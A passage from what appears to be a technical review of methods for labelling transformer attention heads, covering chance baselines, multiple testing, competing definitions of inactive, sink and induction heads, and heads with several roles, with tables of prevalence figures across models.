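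The control is evidence that a 15% cutoff excludes most chance results, but it doesn't show that the cutoff needs to be that high. Elhelo and Geva say lower cutoffs could also have been justified. They chose 15% so that a labelled head would encode a substantial share of the pairs.

### Random target positions

A third approach keeps the trained model but measures the score at a randomly chosen position. This accounts for attention patterns unrelated to the head type being tested.

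In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured the cosine between a head's output and its value vector for the current token. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, so a high value might suggest that the head mainly passes on information about the current token. They then measured the cosine with the value vector of a random earlier token. Across 5,408 heads in nine models, this second cosine was 48% to 63% as large as the first. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine was 0.340 for the current token and 0.198 for a random one.

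The same paper found that attention to the first token in GPT-2 averaged 0.403, far above the 0.003 average for each of the next three tokens.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu calibrates the induction score against a null, which measures attention to a random position instead of the induction target. Xu makes 500 such draws for each model and takes the 99th percentile of their scores, which is about 2× in Pythia 1B.

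If none of Pythia 410M's 384 heads had any tendency towards induction, about 1% of them, or 4 heads, should score above the 99th percentile. Instead, 71 heads (18.5%) did, which suggests that about 5% of those passed by chance. This estimate is rough because the 99th percentile of 500 draws depends on the five or so highest. The true chance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%, or one to eight heads, which is still far below 71 (own calculation).

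The table gives the results for all five models. Xu reports the shares that passed, and the expected and actual numbers are own calculations.

| Model | Heads | Expected above the null by chance | Share above the null | Number above the null | Number above 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 1.4 | 18.1% | 26 | not given |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.8 | 18.5% | 71 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 1.3 | 25.8% | 33 | 3 |
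| OLMo 1B | 256 | 2.6 | 4.7% | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 2.6 | 27.3% | 70 | 4 |

Every model has many more heads above the null than chance would predict, but most of these heads score far below the 50× cutoff that Xu uses for induction heads. By the printed formula, a score of 2× means 0.8% of the head's attention goes to the target. In Pythia 410M, 60 heads attend to the target more than chance predicts but not enough to reach 50×.

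Xu links the differences between the three larger models to their shares of first-token heads. The evidence for this is thin. OLMo 1B and OLMoE have similar shares of first-token heads (81% and 76%), but 4.7% of heads are above the null in OLMo 1B, compared with 27.3% in OLMoE.

Random targets can also produce very high scores. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, the highest random-target score was 482×, compared with 182× for the best real induction score. Xu found that the highest random score also exceeded the best real one at two of four earlier points in training. Xu attributes this to heads that concentrate on a single position, which a random draw occasionally hits. Across the five points, the highest random score ranged from 7× to 768×, while the 99th percentile stayed between 1.45× and 2.08×. This is a good reason to base the cutoff on the percentile rather than the maximum.

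A head could also reach 50× by chance. At the end of training, between one and about five of the 500 draws exceeded 50×. At that rate, we would expect 0.3 to 1.3 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B to pass by chance (own calculation), and three passed. The score alone therefore leaves some doubt about whether all three are induction heads. Removing them provides stronger evidence, because it almost eliminates the model's ability to continue the repeated pair.

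### Testing many heads for many types

Surveys involve thousands of tests, so even a 1% risk of a false label on each test adds up. Testing 384 heads for six types takes 2,304 tests, of which about 23 would pass by chance. If the tests were independent, about 6% of heads would get at least one label even if no head had any special behaviour. With 20 types, the figure would be 18% (own calculation). Adding detectors therefore raises coverage even when the new labels are meaningless.

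Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a randomly initialised BERT, where some activations correlate "significantly" with the sentiment of film reviews.

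The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 2,304 tests and an overall rate of 5%, each p-value would have to be below about 0.00002. Such small values need many random draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for estimating a p-value from B draws:

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the observed one) ÷ (B + 1)

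With 500 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no head could pass the corrected test. Passing would require more than 46,000 draws (own calculation). The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false labels among all labels given. This suits a survey better, because a prevalence figure is still useful with a few wrong labels if their share is known.

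Pande and colleagues tested every combination of head and role separately at the 5% level, which makes 576 tests for each task with four roles. A Bonferroni correction would have made little difference, raising the average a head needs from 3.10 to 3.24 if the standard deviation is 2 (own calculation). The random-matrix control in MAPS already accounts for multiple comparisons across relations, because Elhelo and Geva tested each random matrix for the same relations as the trained heads.

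Xu acknowledges that trying many patterns creates a multiple-testing problem and suggests first limiting the search to heads that score as specialised on a separate measure. However, the counts of induction heads come from a search of all heads, without this safeguard.

Trying several nulls also gives researchers extra chances to find a favourable result. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares groups of heads in a model that handles images and text with two kinds of random groups. Both kinds match the original group's number of heads in each layer, and one also matches how much the heads attend to images. One group of heads outranked all 20 random groups matched on both layer and attention, but not all 20 matched only on layer. Reporting only the first comparison would make the result look stronger than it is.

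### A tendency is not a function

Beating a suitable null shows that a head has a real tendency, such as attending to the induction target more than to a random position, but not that this tendency is what the head contributes to the model. Of the OLMoE heads described above, a test against chance would count the one that scores 20× as an induction head, although the task hardly depends on it, and would miss the duplicate-token head that the task does depend on, because it scores no more than 1×.

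Basavaraj and Kumar tested whether subtracting the null makes a score better at predicting a head's effect on the model. For one head at a time, they removed the part of its output that points along the current token's value vector and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The table shows how closely the ranking of heads by each of two scores matched their ranking by the size of this effect, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

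| Model | Correlation with the cosine | Correlation with the cosine minus the null |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.03 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the null made the results more consistent between models, but the correlations remained weak, and in GPT-2 the original cosine was the better predictor. Noise in the measured effects explains some of the weakness. When Basavaraj and Kumar measured the effects separately on two halves of their texts, the results correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2, but only at 0.42 in Pythia 160M and 0.53 in Pythia 410M. The cosine was almost perfectly repeatable, with correlations above 0.99 in all three models, so a highly reliable score can still be a poor predictor of what happens when the behaviour it measures is removed.

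## One head type measured in several ways

Two surveys can report different numbers of inactive heads in the same model because they define "inactive" differently. One may count heads that attend mostly to the first token, and the other may count heads whose output is close to zero. Changing the cutoffs won't reconcile the results, because the two measures rank the heads in different orders.

Even "attends mostly to the first token" has several definitions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) counts a head as a sink if the first token gets at least 30% of its attention, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) uses the same cutoff. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares two stages of training and counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token rises at every position in the sample. That rule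 would count a head that goes from 1% to 2% at every position but not one that stays at 95%. It suits the paper's purpose of excluding heads that are still turning into sinks, but it would give a very different prevalence from the 30% cutoff.

### Twelve scores for an inactive head

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough comparison of definitions. The study covers 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and uses six basic scores, some of which measure the norm (length) of a vector.

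| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| First-token attention | it gives the first token a lot of attention on average |
| Attention entropy | it concentrates its attention on a few tokens |
| First-token value norm | the first token's value vector is short |
| Average value norm | its value vectors are short on average |
| Last-token output norm | its output at the last position is short |
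| Average output norm | its output is short on average over all positions |

Each score also has a relative version, which divides it by the average for all heads in the same layer, making twelve scores in total. The relative versions are useful because typical norms vary widely with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 could be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

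To see whether the scores agree, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each cutoff to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the intersection over union for each pair of scores, the number of heads selected by both divided by the number selected by at least one. The highest value was 0.58, for the average and last-token output norms. Two sets of equal size with that value share 73% of their heads, while two random sets of 10% would have an intersection over union of about 0.05 (own calculation).

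First-token attention selected few of the same heads as any score except its own relative version. For each of the other scores, fewer than 19% of the selected heads were also among those with the highest first-token attention, compared with 10% expected by chance. So a survey based on first-token attention and one based on output norms could both classify 10% of this model's heads as inactive but select mostly different heads.

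### Testing the labels by zeroing heads

Low overlap doesn't show which score is better at finding heads that can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-choice questions, by setting the outputs of the selected heads to zero. They varied each score's cutoff to select up to about 30% of heads, and recorded the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The table averages their results by family (own calculation, except for the last row).

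| Models | Verified by first-token attention | Verified by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (4) | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 (4) | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (6) | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The 12.2% somewhat overstates the alternatives' performance, because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on the same test that produces the result. The relative version of average output norm was the best overall and came first in eight models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it verified 7.3% of heads, compared with 8.8% for the best score in that model. First-token attention beat all eleven alternatives in three models, by small margins.

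Much of the gap also comes from OLMo-2, whose four entries are one base model and three fine-tuned versions of it. Among the eight base models in the study, the averages are 6.3% for first-token attention and 10.2% for the best alternative (own calculation). First-token attention still misses many removable heads, but the gap is about half the reported one.

First-token attention misses some heads partly because the sink is not always the first token. In the examples that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plot, OLMo-2 splits its sink attention between two tokens, and the sink in Qwen2.5-7B tends to be the second token. First-token attention verified only 1.3% of heads in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 11.0% in Qwen2.5-14B, where the sink is the first token.

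The procedure selects heads afresh for each input and averages the results, so the 12% figure also does not measure the share of heads that are permanently idle. A model in which the same 12% of heads were always inactive would get the same figure as one in which every head was inactive on 12% of inputs. At least some heads do switch on and off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but puts its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text.

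### Why a first-token head can have a large output

When a head gives most of its attention to the first token, its output is small only if that token's value vector is short. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) assumes that the vector is approximately zero. Under this assumption, a head with 90% of its attention on the first token produces 10% of the output it would produce if all its attention went to the other tokens in the same proportions.

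The accuracy of the approximation depends on the model. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* measured the first token's value norm in five models and found medians between 0.05 and 0.30 of the typical value norm in the same head. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 10% on one typical token, its output norm is then between 0.10 and 0.27 of a typical value norm. A head with no sink that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has an output norm of about 0.33, because value vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out (own calculation from the paper's median angles for Llama and Mistral). An "inactive" head at the upper end of the range therefore writes almost as much as this "active" one.

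Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turned this reasoning into a bound. Let a head give the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, let its output norm be at most δ, and let V be the largest value norm. Then the norm of the sink's value vector v must satisfy:

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) ÷ (1 − ε)

With 90% of the attention on the sink and V = 1, the output norm can be below 0.05 only if the sink's value norm is below about 0.17 (own calculation). Attention patterns alone aren't enough to check this condition in a survey.

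Fesser and colleagues found sinks of both kinds in DINOv2-G, a vision model, and the two kinds have similar-looking attention maps. Some sinks had value norms less than a fifth of the usual size, and setting those values to zero changed little. Others had normal value norms and added nearly the same vector at every position, and zeroing their values substantially changed the model's later representations.

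Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, describe a similar case in a language model, GPT-2 small, where three early heads attend mainly to the first token at 90–100% of positions. The first token's value vector is the same each time, but the attention it receives changes smoothly with the position of the current token, so the size of its contribution encodes that position. The position signal these heads write is at least about as large as the one the model starts with.

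Later heads use this information. Adler and colleagues removed the position signal from the outputs of these three heads and two others that carry it, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 0.0117. Removing the same component from other heads in the second layer raised the loss by 0.0003. The effect was small in absolute terms but more than twice as large for tokens inside numbers. A detector based on first-token attention would label all three heads inactive.

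Small outputs are a more direct sign of inactivity, but the label can be misleading here too. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calibrated the relative output-norm score to select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, which took a cutoff of 0.457. The same score did best for that model in the zeroing test, where 19.5% of heads were verified as inactive, so the cutoff there must have been higher. Some of the heads they call inactive therefore have outputs nearly half as large as the average for their layer, although the model could do without them on MMLU.

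The share of verified heads also depends on where the output is measured. The study measures it before the head's output matrix, O, which can lengthen or shorten it. Measuring after O in three models left the average share almost unchanged (8.3% instead of 8.6%), but each model's share rose or fell by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Cutoffs that depend on the dataset

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also asked what cutoff would select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks, including PIQA and WinoGrande. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

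| Benchmark | First-token attention above | Relative output norm below |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |

The largest first-token cutoff is 3.4 times the smallest, while the output-norm cutoffs differ by less than 10%. All three first-token cutoffs are below 0.3, so under the common 30% rule, fewer than 15% of this model's heads would count as sinks on each benchmark. The 15% that meet the first-token cutoff on MMLU include heads that give the first token only 8% of their attention.

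Input length probably explains much of the difference. MMLU prompts in this study include five worked examples and are about 3,000 tokens long, whereas PIQA prompts include no examples. A head that spread its attention evenly would have an average score over all positions of 0.003 on a 3,000-token input but 0.090 on a 50-token one, which is above the MMLU cutoff (own calculation).

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fixed the first-token cutoff at 0.077 and gave the model increasingly long excerpts from three web pages. The share of "inactive" heads fell steadily as the excerpts grew. With the output-norm score, the share was noisy for short excerpts and then stabilized.

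The dataset also changes which heads count as inactive. With first-token attention, the inactive heads on MMLU were mostly in later layers, including more than 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, more than half of the heads in layer 3 were inactive. The output-norm score gave a similar distribution across layers on all three benchmarks. This comparison somewhat favours the output norm, because only that score is divided by the layer average. Dividing by the average removes any change that affects a whole layer equally, and might have made the first-token score more consistent across datasets too.

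### How the benchmark and the tolerance shape the 12%

A head passes the zeroing test if the model still does well enough on a chosen task. The result depends on the task, as these averages over the 14 models show.

| Benchmark | Verified by first-token attention | Verified by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that 12% is a conservative estimate. It is the lowest of the three estimates, but all three benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that the model answers in a single step. They note that zeroing one wrongly chosen head could spoil the rest of a longer generated answer, and leave testing such answers to future work.

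A 1% tolerance also allows more damage on some benchmarks than on others. Suppose that zeroing heads reduces the model to guessing on some questions it used to get right. It will still guess a quarter of them correctly on MMLU and half on PIQA, where each question has two options. A loss of one percentage point therefore means damage to 1.3% of all questions on MMLU and 2% on PIQA (own calculation). WinoGrande also has two options but gives a much lower figure than PIQA, so guessing can explain only part of the difference.

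The share of verified heads can also change sharply even when the scores barely change. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning had almost no effect on the distribution of any score. On MMLU, however, the share of heads verified with the best alternative score rose from 8.3% in the base OLMo-2 model to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. On PIQA, the share verified with first-token attention rose from zero in Llama-3.1-8B to 31.3% in its instruction-tuned version, about the most that the test allows. Such jumps are likely when accuracy stays close to the 1% line over a wide range of cutoffs, because a small shift then greatly changes the cutoff at which accuracy crosses the line.

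In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that scored highest on first-token attention, using one fixed set for each model and sparing the first and last layers. Removing 12.5% of the heads in Gemma-3-4B lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 59.7% to 59.4%. By the 1% standard, ranking heads by first-token attention therefore identifies at least 12.5% of that model's heads as inactive, compared with an average of 4.6% in the other study.

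In the same experiments, the effect of removing heads depended heavily on the task. With 12.5% of its heads removed, Qwen3-4B fell from 70.1% to 69.0% on MMLU, but from 86.1% to 31.7% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that require a written solution. A researcher who used GSM8K for the test would conclude that many of the removed heads are essential.

Sok and colleagues also include the test result in their definition. They define a sink head as one that attends strongly to the first token and has almost no effect when removed. By that definition, sink heads are always redundant, and the three position-writing heads in GPT-2 small might not count as sink heads.

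### Induction heads by mechanism and by behaviour

Induction heads have had two definitions from the start. Elhage and colleagues defined them by a two-head mechanism that starts with a previous-token head, whereas Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour, prefix matching and copying. A head with the mechanism will show the behaviour, but a head could also show it through a different mechanism, such as matching the last three tokens instead of one.

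The standard test can't distinguish these heads because, when a random string repeats in full, almost every position that matches on one token also matches on the two before it. To separate them, a researcher would need inputs in which a token recurs after different predecessors. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from other experiments, such as Xu's finding that removing the previous-token heads of Pythia 1B stops induction.

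Researchers who share a behavioural definition of induction heads still disagree about whether to test copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough, citing earlier work in which nearly all heads seemed able to copy. If most heads copy, a copying score does little to distinguish induction heads from the rest, but it can still rule out a head that attends to the right token and writes something else.

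*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping the copying test. It uses an induction score to trace which training examples promote induction, and a score based on prefix matching alone traced them less well than one that also measured what the head writes.

The choice of criteria can greatly change the count. The copying cutoff in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* removed all but seven of the heads that had passed the prefix-matching test, though a rule requiring only some copying would remove fewer.

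Attention sinks complicate the prefix-matching score too. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) multiply each attention weight by the norm of the token's value vector and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, whose value norm is a tenth of the usual size, and the other 10% on the induction target. Its ordinary score is 0.10 and its value-weighted score is 0.53 (own calculation). With the cutoff of 0.3 used in *What Survives the Reset*, it counts as an induction head only under the value-weighted score.

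### Random tokens, ordinary text and fuzzy matches

A strong induction head may do very little on ordinary text. Adler and colleagues measured how far each head's output differs from the output predicted from its average attention between pairs of token types. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third on web text, but four of them showed the model's largest increases when the same text appeared twice in a row. In Gemma-2-2B, the head with the highest induction score (0.94) ranked 203rd of 208 on web text. It ranked third when Adler and colleagues averaged the results by token type first, so a head's rank can depend heavily on the order of averaging.

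The opposite can also happen, because a test on repeated random tokens removes every pattern except the repetition. A head that uses context in richer ways may then respond only to the repeats and look like a pure induction head. Two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so a survey based on those scores could label them induction heads.

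Ordinary text also contains inexact matches. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads often match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between opposites. They traced the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and found that it matches line endings by similar sound but copies the token it attends to, as a literal induction head would. Such a head functions as an induction head, but the usual score can miss it.

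Feucht and colleagues argue that some of these heads are a separate type, which they call concept induction heads. In their example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to recur, a token induction head attends to "w", the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to "wing", where the model has gathered the meaning of the whole word.

One test for token induction heads and concept induction heads inserts a head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage into a prompt without the repetition. A token induction head should make the next random token more likely. A concept induction head should make the second token of the coming word more likely, which suggests that it carries the whole word. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both.

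Removing the top token induction heads from Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying nonsense, but it could still translate words. When the top concept induction heads were removed instead, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. The split was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression when it should have copied the loop exactly.

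A survey that uses only random tokens will count mostly token induction heads, and will identify them imperfectly. In Llama-2-7B, a head's attention to the next random token correlated at 0.63 with its measured effect on copying that token. A few heads also fit more than one type. For example, the third-strongest token induction head in Llama-2-7B often attends to the ends of words as well.

Other heads that depend on context may be missing from both groups. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, researchers replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads relied heavily on the distant text but scored low on the standard induction test. Nobody established what those heads were doing. They may perform a kind of induction that the test's random tokens don't trigger, or something missing from the usual lists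 of head types.

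## Heads with more than one role

Most of the surveys described so far give each head at most one label. But a head can score highly for several types, so the count for each type depends on how the survey labels such heads.

### Three labelling rules

A best-class rule assigns a head the type with its highest score, if that score passes the cutoff. An all-classes rule assigns it every type whose score passes. A largest-share rule samples the head's behaviour and assigns the type that explains the most of it, even if that is a small part.

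The table shows ten invented heads. Each row gives the percentage of a head's behaviour that fits each type, and the percentage that fits none.

| Head | Previous-token | Induction | First-token | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 35 | 50 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| G | 10 | 0 | 65 | 25 |
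| H | 10 | 20 | 15 | 55 |
| I | 25 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| J | 15 | 25 | 5 | 55 |

With a cutoff of 30% for the best-class and all-classes rules, the prevalence figures are:

| Label | Best class | All classes | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Induction | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| First-token | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| No label | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Under both the all-classes and largest-share rules, 30% of heads are induction heads. But these are C, D and E under the all-classes rule and E, H and J under the largest-share rule, so two surveys could report the same prevalence with only one head in common. The all-classes figures for the three types also add up to 100%, although three heads have no label, because B, C and D each count twice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* requires the best score to exceed the next by a factor of 1.5, which would leave B, C and D without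 a label and reduce coverage from 70% to 40%.

### A first-token head that performs induction

Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M (L11H14) is a real case like C and D. Xu reports a first-token score of 287× and an induction score of 124×, so it counts as a first-token head under a best-class rule. Yet removing it halves the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated pair, from about 74 correct predictions in 2,000 to about 37 (own calculation from the reported percentages). Under an all-classes rule with a cutoff of 50×, it is also one of the model's 11 induction heads.

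If Xu's baseline is the average attention to all non-target positions, as the large scores suggest, L11H14 gives about 53% of its attention to the first token and 33% to the induction target (own calculation). These are averages over many sequences, so the head might divide its attention this way every time, or it might attend almost entirely to the target on some sequences and to the first token on others. If it switches, it may attend to the first token by default when it finds no match. L11H14 would then be an induction head with a single function, and Xu's label of "multi-purpose head" would be misleading. The first-token score alone doesn't establish a second purpose.

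Best-class labels miss other induction heads in the same model. Three of the 11 induction heads were among the 30 heads that ranked highest on Xu's separate measure of specialisation, but only one of those 30 had induction as its best class, so at least two of the three had another label. When Xu removed a group of three heads, some of which had induction as their second-best type, accuracy fell by 77%.

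For models in which most heads are first-token heads, Xu therefore recommends screening every head for one type at a time, regardless of its scores for other types. Xu's induction groups follow this rule, but the previous-token groups contain only heads whose best type is previous-token. Xu finds that the previous-token group is two to four times as large as the induction group, but the two counts use different labelling rules as well as different cutoffs. Screening every head for the previous-token type as well would either enlarge that group or leave it the same size.

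### Labelling by the largest share

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied a largest-share rule to a two-layer model with 16 heads. They replaced a head's output with its average and, from 100,000 samples of training text, collected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most. They then checked each token against four patterns in a fixed order:

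1. induction
2. bracket matching, which includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor"
3. skip n-grams, which are common sequences of tokens with a gap, such as "prevent … from"
4. n-grams, which are common sequences without a gap.

The procedure checks patterns in order and stops at the first one that fits a token. The head receives the label of the pattern that explains the most tokens. In one example, a head with 30% bracket matching, 10% skip n-grams, 20% n-grams and 40% unexplained tokens counts as a bracket-matching head. The researchers acknowledge that a single missing pattern might explain the other 40%, in which case the head should be labeled with that pattern instead, so they also inspected the tokens by hand.

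Three heads in their model received the bracket-matching label. The pattern explained 98% of the sampled tokens for one head, 43% for another and 23% for the third. Inspecting the third head showed that the automatic test had missed many bracket-like cases, such as text set off by several spaces, so the percentage probably understates how well the label fits. The label also describes this head only at the end of training, since earlier it had helped to complete words such as "transformation".

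The order of the tests matters because the paper defines bracket matching as a special case of skip n-grams. If the first test used the general definition of skip n-grams, it would count every bracket-matching token as a skip n-gram, and no head could receive the bracket-matching label. The actual skip n-gram test uses a preset list of phrases, so reversing the order would have a smaller effect. But skip n-grams explain 33% of the tokens for the 43% head, so moving a little over 5% of its tokens from bracket matching to skip n-grams would change its label (own calculation).

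The sample consists of the tokens for which the head matters most, so the shares may not describe what it does on ordinary text. Oskin instead divided all the attention of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, excluding sinks, among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to content words at least 65 tokens back. The median head's largest operation accounts for only 23% of its attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

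Counting heads by their largest operation also gives different proportions from measuring attention directly. The previous token is the largest operation for 214 heads, or 21% of the model's heads, but receives only 8.1% of all non-sink attention. Distant content is the largest for 490 heads, or 48%, and receives 18.4%. It may be the largest for so many heads partly because the category covers so many tokens. Halfway through one of Oskin's 2,048-token passages, more than 90% of the tokens outside the opening sink region are at least 65 tokens back (own calculation), so a head could attend mostly to distant tokens without preferring them. A largest-share rule has no chance baseline to correct for this.

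Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once. The census is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its categories divide recent text into distance bands, such as 9 to 16 and 17 to 64 tokens back. A head whose attention fades smoothly with distance has one role but falls into several categories. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads.

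### Overlapping roles in BERT

When categories are related, one behaviour can also get several names. Pande and colleagues used an all-classes rule, testing each of BERT's heads for every role independently. Across four language tasks, 42% to 89% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, with an average of 71%. The heads' syntactic and local scores had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.85.

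Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to the fact that grammatically related words are often close together. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the two tokens on each side, in a 40-token input. Each of the five tokens receives eight times the attention it would get if the head attended evenly to the whole input. If the grammatically related word is among the five half the time, the head's average syntactic score is 4, which passes the cutoff of 3 even though the head's attention depends only on position (own calculation).

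The details fit this explanation. Heads that link verbs and their subjects overlapped with those that attend to the next few tokens, and heads that link verbs and their objects overlapped with those that attend to the previous few. Pande and colleagues note that some earlier studies called a head syntactic only if it predicted grammatical relations better than a guess based on position. Such a comparison would separate heads that are sensitive to grammar from those that only attend to nearby tokens.

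Delimiter heads, which attend to BERT's special markers, overlap with the other roles for a different reason. They make up 73% of heads on average, so any other group will contain many of them. Attending to these markers may also be BERT's equivalent of defaulting to an attention sink, which would make a delimiter head with a syntactic role similar to L11H14. Block heads, which attend within a sentence, had little overlap with local or syntactic heads, so an all-classes rule does not always produce high overlap.

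When the researchers divided the roles more finely, into nine, one head qualified for eight of them. The nine include attending to earlier neighbours, later neighbours, subjects and objects, so the eight labels may describe far fewer distinct behaviours.

### Heads that do unrelated things

Evidence that a head has several roles is stronger if it shows that the head's behaviours differ and that each affects the model's predictions. Researchers showed this informally for one head in a four-layer model trained on web text and code. They classified about 5 million rows of its attention pattern, each showing where the head attended from one position, and labelled a row only if one behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common behaviour was attending to a few preceding tokens, and the second most common was inactivity. Many rows fitted no definition. At line breaks followed by certain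 amounts of indentation, about 87% of rows were unclassified. In most of these, the head probably attended to an earlier line with deeper indentation, a behaviour missing from the original list.

The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour occurred, they redirected the head's attention to the first token and measured how often the model still predicted the right next token.

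| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct with the head intact | Correct with attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that ablating a head with several roles can show that the head matters, but not which role is responsible. Intervening at a single position largely avoids this problem. Redirecting the head at other positions had little effect, so the damage came from the behaviour the prompt was meant to elicit. Because the prompts were designed to depend on these behaviours, the percentages don't indicate how much the head matters in ordinary text.

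Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the search to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They trained one on the combined outputs of the heads in each layer. Each feature is a list of numbers that divides into one piece per head, and the length of a head's piece indicates how much it contributes. If d(i, k) is head k's piece of feature i, then:

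head k's share of feature i = ‖d(i, k)‖ ÷ Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares and looked at the text that activated them. They counted a head as possibly having a single role only if all ten features were closely related. Fourteen heads met this condition, so they estimated that at least 90% of heads have multiple unrelated roles. "Unrelated" had no numerical definition and was left to human judgement.

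The condition is strict, and eight more heads in the same inspection had only one or two features that didn't fit. Counting those heads as single-role would lower the estimate from 90% to 85% (own calculation). All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text, but the researchers counted it as multi-role because some of the topics are unrelated. They granted that it might be a general context head. An autoencoder can also split one behaviour into many features, as it did with induction, where it found hundreds, each for a different next token. The connection between those features is easy to see, but an inspector could miss a subtler one and count too many roles.

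Other errors would make the estimate too low. A head with ten related features may have further roles lower in the ranking. The ranking also favours features that few other heads contribute to, so it can miss a role that several heads share.

Kissane and colleagues checked one multi-role head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and helps to complete web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 does two unrelated things, but for most of the other heads counted in the 90% figure, the only evidence is the inspection.

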